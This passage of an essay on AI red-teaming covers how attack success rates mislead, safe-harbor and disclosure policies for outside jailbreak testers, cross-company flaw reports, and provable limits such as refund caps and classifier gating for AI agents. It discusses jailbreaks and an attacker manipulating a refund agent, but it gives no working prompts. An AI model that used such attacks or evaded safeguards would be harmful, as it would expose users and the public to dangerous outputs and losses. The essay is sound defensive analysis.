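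Attackers also choose their attempts, whereas the formula treats attempts as random draws. Suppose one type of prompt in 10,000 always works and the rest never do. Testers who try 3,000 types at random have a 74% chance of finding none that work. Their bound of 0.1% would then be correct for a random prompt, but an attacker who learns of a working prompt succeeds every time. The same problem applies to smart contracts, because a thief needs only one exploit and is unlikely to pick transactions at random.

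Comparing models by attack success per attempt can overstate how much better one resists a persistent attacker. Gray Swan's tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's chemical safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The roughly 37 extra attempts would delay a determined attacker by perhaps an hour.

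A customer judging a clean result should ask how many different people and methods were involved and whether the testers were still making progress when the contest ended. If the best entrant passed two questions in the first week and six in the last, the organizer stopped too soon. FAR.AI measures how much money an attacker has to spend, which is more informative than a success rate because the attacker may spend it on learning and on choosing good attacks. But this figure reflects only what FAR.AI's own attackers could do.

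### Legal protection for outside testers

Someone who tests a model without an invitation looks much like an attacker. They may break the terms of service, lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow a disclosure policy, and that they also protect these researchers from losing their accounts. To decide who qualifies, a company could rely on an independent body or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

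The second promise matters more for AI than for smart contracts. A researcher whom a protocol's team dislikes can still read its code on the blockchain, but an AI researcher who loses their account can't test the model at all. The protection also has to start earlier than the Safe Harbor agreement for crypto rescues, which applies only once a theft is in progress.

Companies have good reason to be careful, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a model's answer is just as dangerous if the person who asked for it had permission. Anthropic intends its safeguards for Fable 5 to block penetration testing and bug bounty work, along with real attacks, until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. A workable promise not to punish researchers would cover a registered account and harmless test questions, and would let the company keep blocking the answers.

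Disclosure terms are harder to settle. Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers, and a company may need months to train a model that resists it. But a nondisclosure agreement without an end date lets the company secretly leave the flaw unfixed. If researchers could describe the outcome but not the prompt after a fixed deadline, customers would learn that the safeguard had failed without attackers learning how to bypass it.

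A second proposal concerns flaws that affect several companies. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one agent often worked on others, so a tester who reports a jailbreak to one developer may leave its competitors exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system that passes each report to everyone affected. A tester who found a jailbreak that works on four companies' models would then write one report instead of applying to four programs with different rules, some of which exclude jailbreaks.

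The shared system would be a valuable target, since it would hold working attacks on many products. It could reduce the danger by sending the full prompt only to the affected companies and keeping just a description in its records.

The Fable 5 case gives companies another reason for caution. A competitor and partner reported a jailbreak, and the government's response took the product off the market for more than two weeks, although Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. If any report can have that effect, companies will be reluctant to invite more of them. An agreed severity scale would help regulators tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one before deciding what to do. But companies wrote the first drafts of the scale and benefit from low severity grades, so governments should have outside testers check the grading of at least the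 most serious cases.

### Where proof is possible

No one can currently prove that a large language model will never give a dangerous answer. Researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks, for example that slightly changing the brightness of an image won't change how the network labels it. Modern language models are vastly larger, which makes proofs harder, but the main obstacle is that a proof needs a specification, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "an answer that would help someone build a weapon".

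Proof is much more practical for the ordinary software around the model. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. P is the amount a customer has paid, and R is the total the agent has refunded to that customer. The payment code rejects any new refund x if R + x > P. An engineer can then prove that R ≤ P always holds, by the same reasoning as for the lending contract. The proof covers any request the model could make, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word the agent produces.

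The attacker could still persuade the agent to give a full refund to everyone who asks. A daily limit on total refunds would cap that loss, and the engineer could also prove that the code enforces it. Similar rules can restrict which files an agent opens or whom it emails. But each rule blocks some legitimate work, as a withdrawal limit does.

A company could also prove that its software never sends a user an answer that the classifier hasn't approved. The proof would rule out a class of mistakes that testers might easily miss, such as a rarely used product feature that skips the check, but it wouldn't show that the classifier's decisions are right. The company still has to pay people to look for answers that the classifier should have blocked, and it can afford more testers for this if they don't also have to test the refund limit.
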